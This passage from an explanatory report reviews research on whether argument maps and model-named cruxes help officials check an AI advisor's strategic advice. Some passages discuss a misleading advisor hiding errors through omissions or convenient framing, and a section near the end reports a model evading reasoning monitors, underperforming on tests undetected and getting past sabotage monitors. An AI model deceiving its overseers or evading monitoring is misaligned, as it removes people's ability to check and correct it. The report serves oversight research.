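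The reply is most convincing for claims that the advisor presents as settled, because anyone can test a claim that is written down. It is weaker for omissions, because someone still has to think of what is missing, and the fault-tree experiments suggest that even experienced people do this badly. It is weakest when the advisor picks a convenient investigation or reading of the record, because everything on the map may then be true and the advisor can defend its choice as reasonable.

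Even a proven omission could be an honest mistake, so a pattern would be better evidence. If an honest advisor's omissions were equally likely to favour either side, ten in a row would all favour stricter rules only about once in a thousand times. But the ministry would have to find all ten omissions to see the pattern, and by then it might already have adopted ten rules.

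## Do argument maps help readers find errors?

A map helps the ministry's official check advice only if she notices mistakes in it that she would have missed in a memo. Most research on argument maps instead measures how much students improve after a course in drawing them, whereas the official would receive a finished map. A few recent experiments are closer to her situation.

### Students who draw maps

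Twardy was initially sceptical of argument maps, as he explains in *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking* (2004). Philosophers at Monash University in Australia had compared their teaching with a course at the University of Melbourne, where van Gelder taught critical thinking through argument maps. The Melbourne students improved much more, but Twardy suspected that this came mostly from van Gelder's enthusiasm for his own method. To test this, Twardy took over the lectures, although he was an inexperienced teacher and new to the material.

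Twardy's class of about 135 students still gained 0.72 standard deviations in a semester on the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, compared with about 0.8 in van Gelder's earlier classes. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, and a gain of 0.7 would move a student from the middle of the original scores to above about three quarters of them. Twardy had no control group, but he notes that students typically gain only about 0.34 standard deviations on this test in their first year at university.

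Van Gelder later pooled 26 studies that tested students before and after a one-semester mapping course. The average gain was about 0.7. It was 0.85 in the 15 studies where mapping was the main activity and students had skilled teachers and plenty of homework. For comparison, he cites a gain of about 0.11 from a semester at university alone, and 0.34 from critical-thinking teaching in general, based on Abrami and colleagues' 2008 review of 117 studies.

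These averages come from different students, teachers and tests, so the gap between 0.34 and 0.7 is only a rough guide to what mapping adds. Hitchcock (2017), in *The Effectiveness of Instruction in Critical Thinking*, also finds the largest improvements mainly in courses built on computer-assisted mapping. But he cites two reviews suggesting that the best method may be a unit of critical thinking inside another subject, with a specially trained instructor, class discussion and coaching. Good mapping courses also have many of those features, which may matter more than the diagrams.

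The tests are also weak. Van der Brugge (2018) concludes in *The Use of Argument Mapping in Improving Critical Thinking* that most purpose-built tests of critical thinking fall short of psychologists' standards. Even a reliable test may measure little more than intelligence or careful reading. She still thinks the case for mapping is stronger than the case for any other teaching method. But she took part in a large Melbourne project in 2011 and 2012 that had mixed results, and she suspects maps work mainly by helping teachers teach.

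She was also part of a Princeton team that tried to avoid some of these problems. In *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) compared 105 first-year students who took a 12-week mapping seminar with a control group of 56 who did not, using logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The seminar students' scores rose by 2.6 questions and the control group's by 0.5, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations. The control group had started with slightly higher scores, which left them less room to improve. Adjusting for this reduced the seminar's advantage from about 2.1 questions to 1.5.

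The team also had a grader mark essays without knowing who had taken the seminar. The 15 seminar essays scored 0.87 standard deviations higher than 44 essays from a lecture course, and the grader judged that the seminar students understood the arguments better. This measure is closer to what the ministry wants from its official than a multiple-choice score is.

The size of the measured gain depends heavily on the test. Cullen and colleagues report that in other recent studies that used both tests, the effects on the LSAT questions were a third the size of those on the California test. If the same ratio applied to Twardy's class, its gain on the LSAT questions would be about 0.24 instead of 0.72.

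The Princeton researchers could not assign students to the seminar at random, although many of the control students had wanted a place and not got one. They also say their design can't separate the effect of the diagrams from that of intensive teaching. The control students took no comparable course that taught argument analysis without diagrams.

The bigger problem for the official is that all these students learned by making maps. The Princeton students spent about 100 hours doing this, including classes and problem sets. Their instructors rarely explained the readings because they wanted the students to work out the arguments themselves.

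Twardy reports that his students' most common mistake was to draw joint premises as separate reasons. Even very bright students did this surprisingly often, and though they improved, it remained a problem. An untrained reader could easily make the same mistake when reading a map, and assume that the case for outside review still holds if developers fail to repair the reported faults.

Unstated premises may be easier for the official to spot. Twardy's students knew by heart the rule that every important term in a conclusion must also appear in a premise, but for the first half of the semester they often broke it, probably because they filled in the missing premise in their heads. Twardy says such a gap is trivially easy to see in someone else's map, so an official who knew the rule might apply it to the advisor's map better than the students applied it to their own.

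### Readers who receive a finished map

In *GRAPHIONALE*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave people finished maps of an AI system's reasoning and measured how many errors they caught. For each question, GPT-5.4 wrote an argument map, and the researchers' software presented its content either as a diagram or as text with headings and bullet points, like a typical chatbot reply. Since both versions came from the same map, a difference in results should come from the presentation.

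The 204 participants were American adults recruited online. About half answered verbal puzzles, such as putting seven objects in order from a list of clues. The others answered visual puzzles, which involved working out the missing picture in a grid of shapes. In both groups, each person gave a first answer, read the AI system's reasoning as either a map or text, and then gave a final answer.

Each person answered five easy questions and ten hard ones. On one easy question and four hard ones, the researchers had told the model to argue for a wrong answer. They paid a bonus for correct answers, and a larger one on two of the questions where the model was wrong. The table compares the people who saw maps with those who saw text.

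| What readers did | Hard verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI system's wrong answer | 19.9 points less often | No reliable difference |
| Replaced its wrong answer with the right one | 18.2 points more often | 23.3 points less often |
| Rejected its right answer | No reliable difference | 18.6 points more often |
| Made the right choice about whether to follow it | 5.7 points more often, possibly by chance | 16.5 points less often |

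The maps clearly helped people resist bad reasoning on hard verbal puzzles, and people took no longer to answer. Each person saw four wrong arguments on these puzzles, so a difference of 19.9 points means the maps prevented a little less than one mistake per reader. The maps made no reliable difference on easy verbal puzzles.

The benefit to people's overall judgment was smaller. Four of the ten hard puzzles came with wrong reasoning, so the 19.9-point drop in accepting wrong reasoning should by itself have improved overall judgment (the last row of the table) by about 8 points. The improvement was 5.7 points, which suggests that people with maps also rejected slightly more of the sound reasoning. One participant said, "Once it gets one thing wrong it's hard to follow the logic." An official who reacted this way might reject good advice because of one error in its map.

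Wang and colleagues think the maps failed on the visual puzzles because they described the pictures in words. To check a claim about a shape, readers had to keep the grid in mind while following an abstract diagram. People with maps spent 28 seconds on each puzzle, compared with 37 for people with text. The researchers suggest that the maps gave people a feeling of understanding that replaced checking. It would be worrying if officials skipped checking for this reason, but this is only one interpretation, because the clearest change was that people rejected more correct answers.

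The ministry's question is mostly verbal, so the results for verbal puzzles are more relevant. But strategic advice can also include satellite images, charts and terrain maps. A claim such as "the new buildings are barracks" might be harder to check in a box on an argument map than beside the image.

### Who benefits, and what they prefer

People preferred the less useful format for both kinds of puzzle. Those who solved verbal puzzles with maps caught more errors than those with text, but found their format more demanding, less satisfying and harder to use. Those who solved visual puzzles with maps did worse, but found the maps more engaging and helpful than text.

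*Critical Inker* (2026) reports a similar reaction to another tool, which uses diagrams to show writers the logical structure of their own arguments. In preliminary feedback, participants found the display clear but "complex". The paper suggests that showing the full structure may take more mental effort.

Complexity also bothered the ten people who helped Wang and colleagues design their maps. Some said that reading long sentences in the boxes felt like rereading the text, and others disliked dragging a large diagram around the screen. One suggested a limit of three or four layers with three to five boxes in each. The ministry's map has four layers with at most five claims in each, so it is just within that limit.

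The researchers responded by shortening each box to a few words, with the full sentence available on request, and by letting readers open and close branches. Their experiment therefore tested several features at once. People with maps saw shorter statements first, which may have helped them as much as the links between boxes did. A ministry that asked for a plain diagram with a full sentence in every box might not get the same result.

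The benefit for verbal puzzles also depended on how much the reader enjoys effortful thinking, which Wang and colleagues measured as "need for cognition". Across easy and hard verbal puzzles together, high scorers given maps accepted wrong answers 19.5 points less often than high scorers given text. Among low scorers, the format made no reliable difference. This split left fewer than 30 people in a typical group, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. However, in a separate calculation that used everyone's exact score, maps also reduced acceptance of wrong answers more among people who enjoy effortful thinking, and they increased rejection of correct answers more among the same people.

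If this holds outside the experiment, the ministry should care who reads the map. Many officials probably enjoy working through an argument, but they may have little energy for it by the tenth decision of the day, and a personality measure does not show how someone reads when tired or short of time.

### Professionals working from documents

Puzzles lack much of what makes real decisions hard. Two other systems let people work with long documents, but they provide less evidence about whether structure helps readers find errors.

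*Criticality* (Chang, Srinivasan and Palani, 2026) compared the researchers' own system, also called Criticality, with ChatGPT 5 Pro. Thirteen people each made two decisions based on reports, one with each system. Criticality divides the AI system's reasoning into parts such as the goal, the assumptions and the consequences. Users can edit each part and follow links to passages in the report that support or contradict it. Raters who did not know which system a person had used gave higher marks to the explanations written with Criticality.

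A study with 13 people can detect only a large and consistent advantage. Suppose we counted how many wrote a better explanation with the new system. If the two systems were equally good, 10 or more of the 13 would do better with the same one by chance about 9% of the time. At least 11 would have to do so for the result to pass the usual 5% threshold. A study this small could easily miss a benefit as modest as the one Wang and colleagues found.

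Better explanations also do not necessarily lead to better decisions. Criticality drafts an executive summary from the reasoning, so some of the quality that raters noticed may have come from the system rather than its user. It combines editing, links to evidence and a table for comparing options, so the comparison with ChatGPT cannot show which of these features helped.

Criticality automatically switches off assumptions that have too little support in the report, and leaves them out of later steps unless the user switches them back on. This saves effort when the system judges the evidence fairly, but a dishonest advisor could use it to exclude an inconvenient assumption while leaving it visible.

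*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that extracts claims and evidence from documents and arranges them on a map that both the user and the AI system can work on. The AI system can propose changes, but only the user can accept them. The paper demonstrates the system with a fictional researcher who asks whether a redesigned cancer drug helps patients. The system finds 16 pieces of evidence in favour and 4 against. When she colours the evidence by source, she sees that 12 of the 16 come from studies in mice.

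The only clinical trial in the collection found no extra benefit from the drug. Tumours shrank in 27.7% of patients who received it with an existing treatment, and in 36.0% of those who received the existing treatment alone. The case for the drug depended on the step from mice to people, which none of the papers had stated. GroundWork shows that step in its own box and marks it as inferred, so the user can question it.

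This example illustrates well how a map could help a reader find a crux that she would miss by counting supporting evidence. But the researchers chose the papers and wrote the scenario to show what their system can do. They did not test how often a user would notice the mouse studies, or whether she would notice them just as quickly in a list of sources.

Vink and colleagues also showed GroundWork to four professionals (a consultant, a business executive, a lawyer and an immunologist) in hour-long guided demonstrations. With only four participants and no comparison, these sessions cannot establish how well the system works, but the participants could still point out what the map was missing. The lawyer explained that a Supreme Court decision outweighs any number of lower-court decisions, and the immunologist gave less weight to papers that had not been peer reviewed. A map can show all of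 these sources as equal boxes with equal links.

Vink and colleagues conclude that the role of a piece of evidence in an argument is different from how much it should count, and that an explicit argument can still be wrong. To judge how much last year's trial should count, the ministry's official would need to know, for example, who ran it and how old the models in it were. An advisor can leave such details out of a box without breaking any mapping rule.

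The consultant also said that he or she came to understand documents by sorting through them, and that a ready-made structure would take that process away. This fits the teaching studies, in which people learned by building maps. Vink and colleagues suggest that an AI system could present only part of a structure and let the user complete it, but they have not tested this.

### Trials with intelligence analysts

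Intelligence agencies have paid for larger tests of structured reasoning. In 2016 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), part of the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, launched a programme called CREATE, in which four university teams built online systems to improve analysts' reasoning. IARPA's *Intelligence Value* says the agency hoped structured techniques would reveal the logic of an analysis and its unstated assumptions.

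Van Gelder, who had spent years promoting argument maps, helped lead the University of Melbourne's team. But the team's platform, SWARM, relied mainly on people reading and rating each other's prose. According to *Better Together*, users each wrote a report with their answer and reasoning, commented on other people's reports, and revised their own. They also rated the reports, and the highest-rated one became the basis for the team's final version.

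The University of Melbourne's *The SWARM Platform* claims that the system improved the quality of analysis by more than one standard deviation "in the right conditions", but this is the developers' own summary of their testing. The platform included a structured technique called "Contending Analyses" (van Gelder, Kruger and colleagues, 2020, *Improving Analytic Reasoning via Crowdsourcing and Structured Analytic Techniques*). However, the gain could have come from that technique, from the comments, or from having several people choose the best of several reports. The result therefore gives little support to argument maps, and it suggests that the ministry should consider consulting more people before asking for more structure.

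Monash University's system, BARD, made more use of diagrams. *Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb, Nyberg and colleagues, 2020) describes how small groups use it to build Bayesian networks. Each box in such a network holds probabilities that depend on the boxes linked to it, so changing one updates the rest. Unlike a plain argument map, a Bayesian network can keep reasons that share a source from being counted as independent. The ten weak signs in favour of outside review, for example, might share a source.

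BARD also included online training, report templates, and the Delphi technique, in which group members give their judgments separately, see what the others think, and revise. If people using BARD reasoned better than people working alone, which is how analysts usually work, that wouldn't show how much of the improvement came from the network. As with SWARM, the ministry would have to adopt the whole procedure to expect the same benefit.

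Experiments on the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses come closer to testing a single technique on its own. Richards Heuer developed the technique at the CIA to stop analysts from looking only for evidence that fits their favoured explanation. The analyst draws a table with the possible explanations along the top and the evidence down the side, and marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. The analyst then prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it. Like an argument map, the table is meant to lay out reasoning so that people can check it.

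*Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned the technique with others from the same cohort who had not. Both groups estimated probabilities on a problem with a known correct answer. The analysts who used the technique were better at judging which information was useful, but their probability estimates were slightly less accurate. Both groups also gave an explanation more weight when the problem split it into parts. An advisor could exploit the same effect by splitting boxes on a map.

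A simpler procedure worked much better. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts, which reduced the error by 61%. The ministry could similarly ask several people for separate estimates on a named crux and average their answers, though this would not reveal whether the advisor had named the right crux.

In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 analysts to use the technique or not. Those who had learned it did not follow all of its steps. The evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate.

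These results should lower confidence in any structured format supported only by a plausible rationale. Van Gelder's reasons for mapping, that it makes structure visible and reduces the load on memory, are at least as plausible as Heuer's reasons for his table. However, the analysts had to fill in their tables themselves and may have lost accuracy in doing so. An official who reads a finished map avoids that problem but depends on whoever made it.

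### From puzzles to strategic advice

The verbal puzzles in Wang and colleagues' experiment included all the facts a reader needed. The official's map can show her that the recommendation depends on outside reviewers catching faults that developers miss, but she has to look elsewhere to find out whether they do. A map is therefore likely to help her most with faulty links, such as when the advisor uses a trial on older models to support a claim about frontier models. Wang and colleagues caution that real decisions often involve ambiguity and conflicts of value that don't divide into steps.

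The puzzles also had an answer key, so the researchers could tell that people preferred the wrong format, but a ministry has no such key for its strategic decisions. If it chose between maps and memos by asking officials which they found more helpful, it might abandon maps for the arguments where they help most. Individual officials could make the same mistake for years, because nobody could show them which errors they had missed.

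Another difference is that participants committed to an answer before they saw the AI system's reasoning, so they had something to compare it with. An official who asks an AI system for advice may have no view yet, in which case the map is her first account of the problem. She could write down a provisional answer and her reasons before opening the map, which would take a few minutes. Everyone in the experiment answered first, so the results can't show how much difference answering first makes.

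The wrong arguments in the experiment were also unusually easy to detect. The researchers told GPT-5.4 to defend wrong answers, as a misleading advisor would, but they refined their instructions partly to make the reasoning for those answers visibly flawed. This was a sensible way to test whether people notice flaws, and it applied equally to the maps and the text, but a misleading advisor would try to hide the flaws in its reasoning.

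It would also include more omissions, which the fault-tree experiments suggest readers of diagrams are poor at noticing. Before their experiment, Wang and colleagues examined 60 wrong arguments that the model had produced. Half drew a wrong conclusion from sound evidence, 43% contained false or invented evidence, and 17% left out something essential. (Some had more than one fault.) They chose the wrong arguments for the experiment to match this pattern, so participants had relatively few omissions to find.

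Suppose a map makes the official 20 percentage points more likely than a memo to catch a visible error, but no more likely to catch an omission. If one error in six is an omission, as in the model's wrong arguments, the map improves her chances of catching an error by about 17 points on average. If the advisor learns to hide its errors by leaving things out, so that five in six are omissions, the improvement falls to about 3 points. The map would still expose bad inferences as well as it did in the experiment, but fewer of the advisor's errors would be visible.

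## Can an AI system name the cruxes of its own advice?

The experiments on finished maps tested how well readers check the claims they are given. A crux list also requires the advisor to identify which claims its recommendation depends on. Even an honest advisor that can't do this will send the official to check the wrong claims.

Two papers from autumn 2026 test whether models can name their own cruxes, using forecasts, where the model's conclusion is a single probability. Reber and colleagues compare the cruxes that models name with the points on which the models' own reasoning varies, and Dai and colleagues compare the named cruxes with what moves a prediction market.

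### Three ways to extract cruxes

Reber and colleagues used 59 games from March Madness, the American college basketball tournament, and 15 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. One question was whether the parent company of Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy before May 2026. They collected nine rollouts for each game and about 30 for each Metaculus question before the outcomes were known. They then extracted cruxes in three ways:

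- **In advance.** A model predicts which factual questions the rollouts will disagree on, without seeing any of them.
- **From one rollout.** A model reads one finished rollout and lists the premises that would change its forecast if they were false.
- **From many rollouts.** A model reads the rollouts two at a time and lists the factual questions on which each pair takes opposite sides.

An official who receives a recommendation with a crux list attached gets something like the one-rollout version. Cruxes named in advance would be more useful to her, because she could investigate them before the advisor recommends anything. The researchers treat the cruxes from many rollouts as the standard and ask how well the two methods that take less compute reproduce them.

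### When two cruxes count as the same

In the main analysis, two cruxes match if settling one would necessarily settle the other. For example, "Will world demand for oil have peaked in ten years?" and "Will world demand for oil still be growing in ten years?" are the same crux in different words. A small language model scored how well each pair met this condition, and a clustering procedure grouped the most similar cruxes. The researchers limited each list to 25 cruxes. The 50 cruxes for a basketball game formed about 20 clusters on average.

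The overlap between two lists is the share of clusters that contain cruxes from both. This number is hard to interpret alone, because many cruxes sit in clusters of one, which can't include both lists. The researchers therefore calculated a baseline by keeping the clusters fixed and shuffling the labels that showed which list each crux came from. With 25 cruxes in each list, a cluster of two gets both labels in 51% of shuffles, and a cluster of five in 95%. The baseline is the average of these chances over all the clusters.

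If a model's list resembled a random sample of the cruxes from many rollouts, its overlap would be close to the baseline. The overlap would fall below the baseline if the two lists covered different issues, because most clusters would then contain cruxes from only one list.

### What models name in advance

| Method | Basketball: overlap | Basketball: baseline | Metaculus: overlap | Metaculus: baseline |
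|---|---|---|---|---|
| In advance | 13.4% | 39.2% | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| From one rollout | 18.8% | 25.1% | 48.5% | 44.0% |

The cruxes models named in advance scored well below the baseline in 55 of the 59 games and 13 of the 15 Metaculus questions. (The baselines for one rollout are lower mainly because a single rollout yields fewer than 25 cruxes.) Scoring below a random shuffle means that the models' rollouts consistently disagreed about things other than the ones the models had predicted, though the predicted cruxes may still have been reasonable.

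For the game between Iowa State and Kentucky, for example, the model predicted that the rollouts would disagree about whether free throws would be decisive. One of their actual disagreements was over whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. An official might not call that a crux, since anyone can look it up. Each rollout had read only one of three scouting reports on each team, and the reports differed in the facts they included. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that some of the disagreements may therefore come from which reports a rollout read.

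On Metaculus, the model that named cruxes in advance was at a disadvantage because it had only the question, while the rollouts searched the web. It named as a crux whether Frontier had enough cash, but the rollouts had also found news of a rival airline's bankruptcy and differed on how much it mattered. This disadvantage can't explain the basketball result, because there the model had every report that the rollouts used.

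The researchers also checked whether the models had named the right cruxes too vaguely to match. In the basketball test, only 32% of the cruxes named in advance gave a specific value, such as a team's turnover rate, compared with 91% of those from many rollouts. When the researchers asked for specific cruxes, the share rose from 32% to 97%, but the overlap stayed at about 17%. The gap shrank by a third, from 24.7 points to 16.4, but only because the baseline fell.

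Scatter among the cruxes from many rollouts doesn't seem to explain why the cruxes named in advance matched them poorly. When the researchers split the rollout cruxes into two random halves, the halves overlapped with each other 3.4 times as much as the full set did with the cruxes named in advance.

The researchers also swapped models between roles and found that a model predicted the cruxes of its own forecasts only about one percentage point better than those of another model's forecasts. If this holds for strategic advice, the official would lose little by asking a different AI system to predict the cruxes.

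### One rollout or many

Reading the cruxes off one rollout worked better. On Metaculus questions, these cruxes matched the cruxes from many rollouts about as well as a random sample would. This was a fairly easy test, because the cruxes for a typical question formed only about five clusters.

In the basketball test, one rollout yielded about 12 cruxes, which still covered only 28.6% of the cruxes from many rollouts. A random sample of the same size would have covered 37.8%. The 25 cruxes named in advance covered 25.7%, although there were about twice as many.

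The number of distinct cruxes kept rising with more rollouts and showed no sign of levelling off. Two rollouts of a basketball game yielded about four cruxes, and nine yielded 28. Five of the nine rollouts yielded 61% of the 28, and seven yielded 83%.

The extra comparisons are cheap. Extracting cruxes from all 36 pairs of rollouts for a game cost an estimated 6 to 8 cents, compared with about a tenth of a cent for extracting them from one rollout. Neither figure includes the cost of producing the rollouts. That cost would be higher for a long strategic report, but a ministry could easily afford it for a major decision.

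A bigger problem is the length of the list. In a demonstration, Reber and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 make 30 forecasts of whether the price of using the best AI models would halve by the end of 2027. Comparing the forecasts produced 86 distinct cruxes. The method doesn't rank them, so an official with time to check only three wouldn't know which three matter most.

The study's scoring has the same weakness, because it counts every crux equally, even though missing a crux does little harm if it would barely change the forecast. The researchers suggest weighting each crux by its value of information but leave this to future work. They also did not test whether seeing any of these lists improves people's forecasts.

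The matching itself is uncertain. The researchers chose the matching model's instructions by comparing its results with another language model's judgments, not with people's. That second model found 34 matches in the 2,000 pairs used for the comparison, but only three were between a crux named in advance and one from many rollouts. The overlap depends on matches of this kind, and three examples are little evidence of how reliably the method finds them.

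Most of the models were also small, and larger ones might do better. In the main basketball test, GPT-5.4 nano made the forecasts, predicted their cruxes and extracted cruxes from the rollouts. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also fell below the baseline on the basketball games. GPT-5 nano wrote the Metaculus forecasts. A larger model, GPT-5.4, named the cruxes for those forecasts, but that test had only 15 questions, and asking for a second set of cruxes changed the gap by about ten points. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than the size of the gap.

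In forecasting, the model also answers the same question in every rollout. The ministry's question about outside review has a yes-or-no answer too, so the method could apply to it fairly directly. But if the minister asked for a national strategy on frontier AI, the model might propose entirely different plans in two rollouts. Reber and colleagues leave open how to extract cruxes from answers like these.

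### Cruxes that move a market

Dai and colleagues tested eight models on 293 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. They gave every model the same news articles, up to ten per question, and asked for one crux that would resolve within a set window of at most 30 days. Another AI system then searched the news to find out how and when each crux had resolved.

A crux scored well if the market price for the larger question changed a lot when the crux resolved. The researchers compared the average price in the 24 hours before the resolution with the average in the 24 hours after, and converted the change into bits. The average of these scores over many cruxes estimates their value of information. A crux that the AI system could not resolve scored zero, so vagueness did not raise a model's score.

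For comparison, the researchers calculated the average score for a randomly chosen time in the same window and the score for the best time, chosen with hindsight. The table gives these figures alongside the scores of the top three models and the lowest-scoring one.

| | Score in bits | Average change in price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 2.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 | 2.4 points |
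| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 2.3 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 | 1.9 points |
| Random time | 0.007 | 1.9 points |
| Best moment in hindsight | 0.129 | 13.1 points |

Only the top three models beat random timing by a margin that chance would not easily explain. But on the paper's second estimate of the same quantity, which is based on the change in entropy, no model was reliably better than random timing. The researchers prefer the first estimate because it usually varies less from sample to sample.

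No model could reach the hindsight figure, because some of the largest price changes came from surprises. Market prices also understate how useful some cruxes are. About 64% of the cruxes resolved to "no" because nothing happened before the deadline. Traders can see a deadline approaching, so the price may have moved gradually over the preceding weeks, leaving little change on the last day.

The Louvre jewel theft shows how much a crux's score can depend on timing. The larger question was whether any of the jewels stolen in October 2025 would be returned by the end of December. Claude Opus 4.6's crux was whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect. When the authorities announced two arrests on 25 October, the market's probability rose from about 24% to 43%, and the crux scored 0.135 bits. DeepSeek-V3.1's crux was whether a suspect would be "arrested and charged". The charges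 came four days later, when the probability had already risen in response to the arrests, so that crux scored 0.002 bits.

Someone who had to decide before the arrests would probably have found the two answers about equally useful, since anyone who knew a suspect would be arrested and charged would also know about the arrest. The difference in scores fairly reflects what was news on the day, but not how well each model understood the case.

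The threshold in a crux can also change the answer. Dai and colleagues looked at pairs of cruxes from different models that had very similar wording and both set a numerical threshold. The thresholds differed in 84% of these pairs, and in 24% one crux resolved to "yes" and the other to "no". If the ministry received cruxes that looked the same from two advisors, the official would have to compare the thresholds before concluding that the advisors agreed.

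Scores on single questions are also noisy. One larger question was whether the pop group NewJeans would perform again in 2025. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest models in the test, generated a question about whether the members would appear in public as a group, which scored 0.502 bits. The question from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, one of the strongest, was whether anyone would announce new group activities, and it scored 0.0007 bits.

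### Do better cruxes help other forecasters?

Dai and colleagues also gave each crux and its eventual answer to three other AI models and asked them to forecast the larger question. The models' average Brier score was 0.198 without a crux and improved to 0.176 with Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes and their answers. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

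GPT-5.4's cruxes helped much less, although they had moved the market almost as far. The researchers noticed that many of its highest-scoring cruxes were about public announcements rather than actions. In the ministry's case, a crux such as "Will developers promise to repair reported faults?" might move opinion when developers make the promise, but reveal little about whether they will keep it.

These forecasters had the answers to the cruxes in advance, which a real official would not. The test therefore shows how useful a crux is once someone has answered it, without counting the work of finding the answer. It also compares having an answer with having none, so it doesn't show whether the forecasters would have learned more from a question they chose themselves.

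More capable models named better cruxes. Across the eight models, scores correlated at 0.90 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 tests of AI ability. This suggests that newer models would do better. Dai and colleagues could not easily check this, because a newer model might have learned the outcomes of past questions in training. They suggest running the test on questions that are still open.

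Claude Opus 4.6 closes only about 6% of the gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo's score and the hindsight ceiling.

### Cruxes of the advice and cruxes of the question

A claim can be a crux of the advisor's own reasoning without being one that would change informed opinion, or the other way round.

Suppose the advisor says that the country has 40 qualified reviewers in half of its rollouts and 400 in the other half, and that this affects whether it recommends the rule. The number of reviewers is then a crux of the advice. But if the correct figure is in a published register that everyone in the field has read, confirming it would not change informed opinion. The crux would therefore score near zero on CruxBench, although the official should certainly look up the figure.

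Comparing rollouts can't reveal an assumption that all of them share, such as that developers will repair the faults that reviewers report. But if developers later refused, informed opinion about the rule would shift sharply, so a model that had named this assumption would do well on CruxBench.

Comparing more rollouts can help find assumptions that the model makes often but not always. If 95% of an advisor's rollouts would assume that developers make repairs, nine independent rollouts would all assume it 63% of the time, so comparing them would usually miss the crux. With thirty rollouts, all would assume it only 21% of the time. More rollouts don't help if the model always makes the assumption.

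CruxBench avoids this blind spot only for claims that some event will soon settle. Before the Iraq war, analysts shared an assumption about Saddam Hussein's intentions that no scheduled event would test within 30 days. Many claims behind a strategic recommendation also lack such a test, including the claim that preventing the harm is worth a six-month delay.

### Reasoning that the model does not write down

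Finding cruxes in a rollout also assumes that the model wrote down what its answer depended on. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects the computation behind the answer. Reber and colleagues say that their method finds the cruxes of a forecast's written reasoning, whether or not that reasoning is faithful.

Faithfulness matters more for a crux list than for a map. The official can assess the premises and links on a map regardless of how the advisor arrived at them. But when the advisor lists a crux, it claims that its own recommendation would change if the crux were false.

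The evidence is mixed on whether AI models disclose what influenced their answers. As Reber and colleagues report, Yanda Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, often omit something that influenced the answer. Also in 2025, James Chua and Owain Evans found that these models omit such influences less often than models that answer directly.

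Other researchers ask a model what would change its answer and then check whether it does. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) describes a test in which a model sorts a text into one of two categories and then writes an altered version that should get the opposite answer. The researchers give the altered text to the model in a fresh conversation, so its earlier answer can't influence it. They conclude that explanations of this kind are unreliable. A model could also pass the test by rewriting the whole text, which would reveal little about which parts mattered. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) therefore also measures how small the change is and whether it affects the evidence people consider relevant.

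The ministry could run a similar test on its advisor. If the advisor lists "developers will repair the faults that reviewers report" as a crux, an official could state in the brief that developers have refused to make repairs, then check whether a fresh copy of the advisor still recommends the rule.

She would need to run each version many times. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give different answers to the same input, and that even removing a comma can affect the output. If the advisor recommended the rule in eight of ten runs with the original brief and five of ten with the altered one, the difference could easily be due to chance.

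*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defends models' explanations with a less demanding test. An observer sees a model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to a related one, with or without the model's explanation. The paper reports that observers predict better with the explanation. This is compatible with the less favourable findings, because an explanation can improve predictions on average and still omit something important. For example, the advisor's explanation might help the official predict what the advisor would say about a three-month review without revealing that the advisor favours stricter rules in general.

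AI systems' written reasoning may also be becoming less informative. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its new model GPT-6 Astra said the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI's more detailed report, as quoted by the technology news site The Stack, describes a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor Astra's reasoning.

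Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do when instructed, but not how often it would do so unprompted. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions, and saw no evidence that it hid messages in ordinary-looking text. Still, OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning.

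The design of future models could make this harder. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass their work through the same layers several times before writing the next word. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, the reviewer whose overall estimate of AI risk was higher than his six premises implied, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable.

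If the ministry draws a crux list from an advisor's written reasoning, the list can include only what the advisor wrote. Comparing rollouts can sometimes show that something is missing. If ten rollouts take the same position on every claim but four reject the rule, the difference must come from chance or from something that isn't in the text. The official would then know that the list is unreliable, but not what to add to it. If all ten recommended the rule for the same unwritten reason, she would see ten consistent arguments and no sign that anything was missing.

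## Does settling the named cruxes settle the disagreement?

Suppose the advisor's crux list is accurate and complete, and the official gets a clear answer to every claim on it. She may still doubt the recommendation, or find that the safety team and the trade department disagree as much as before. Alexander would expect this, since in his experience people who lose one factual point move on to another. The double crux method is meant to prevent this by having both sides look for the claim that would change their minds.

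### A claim that could change both minds

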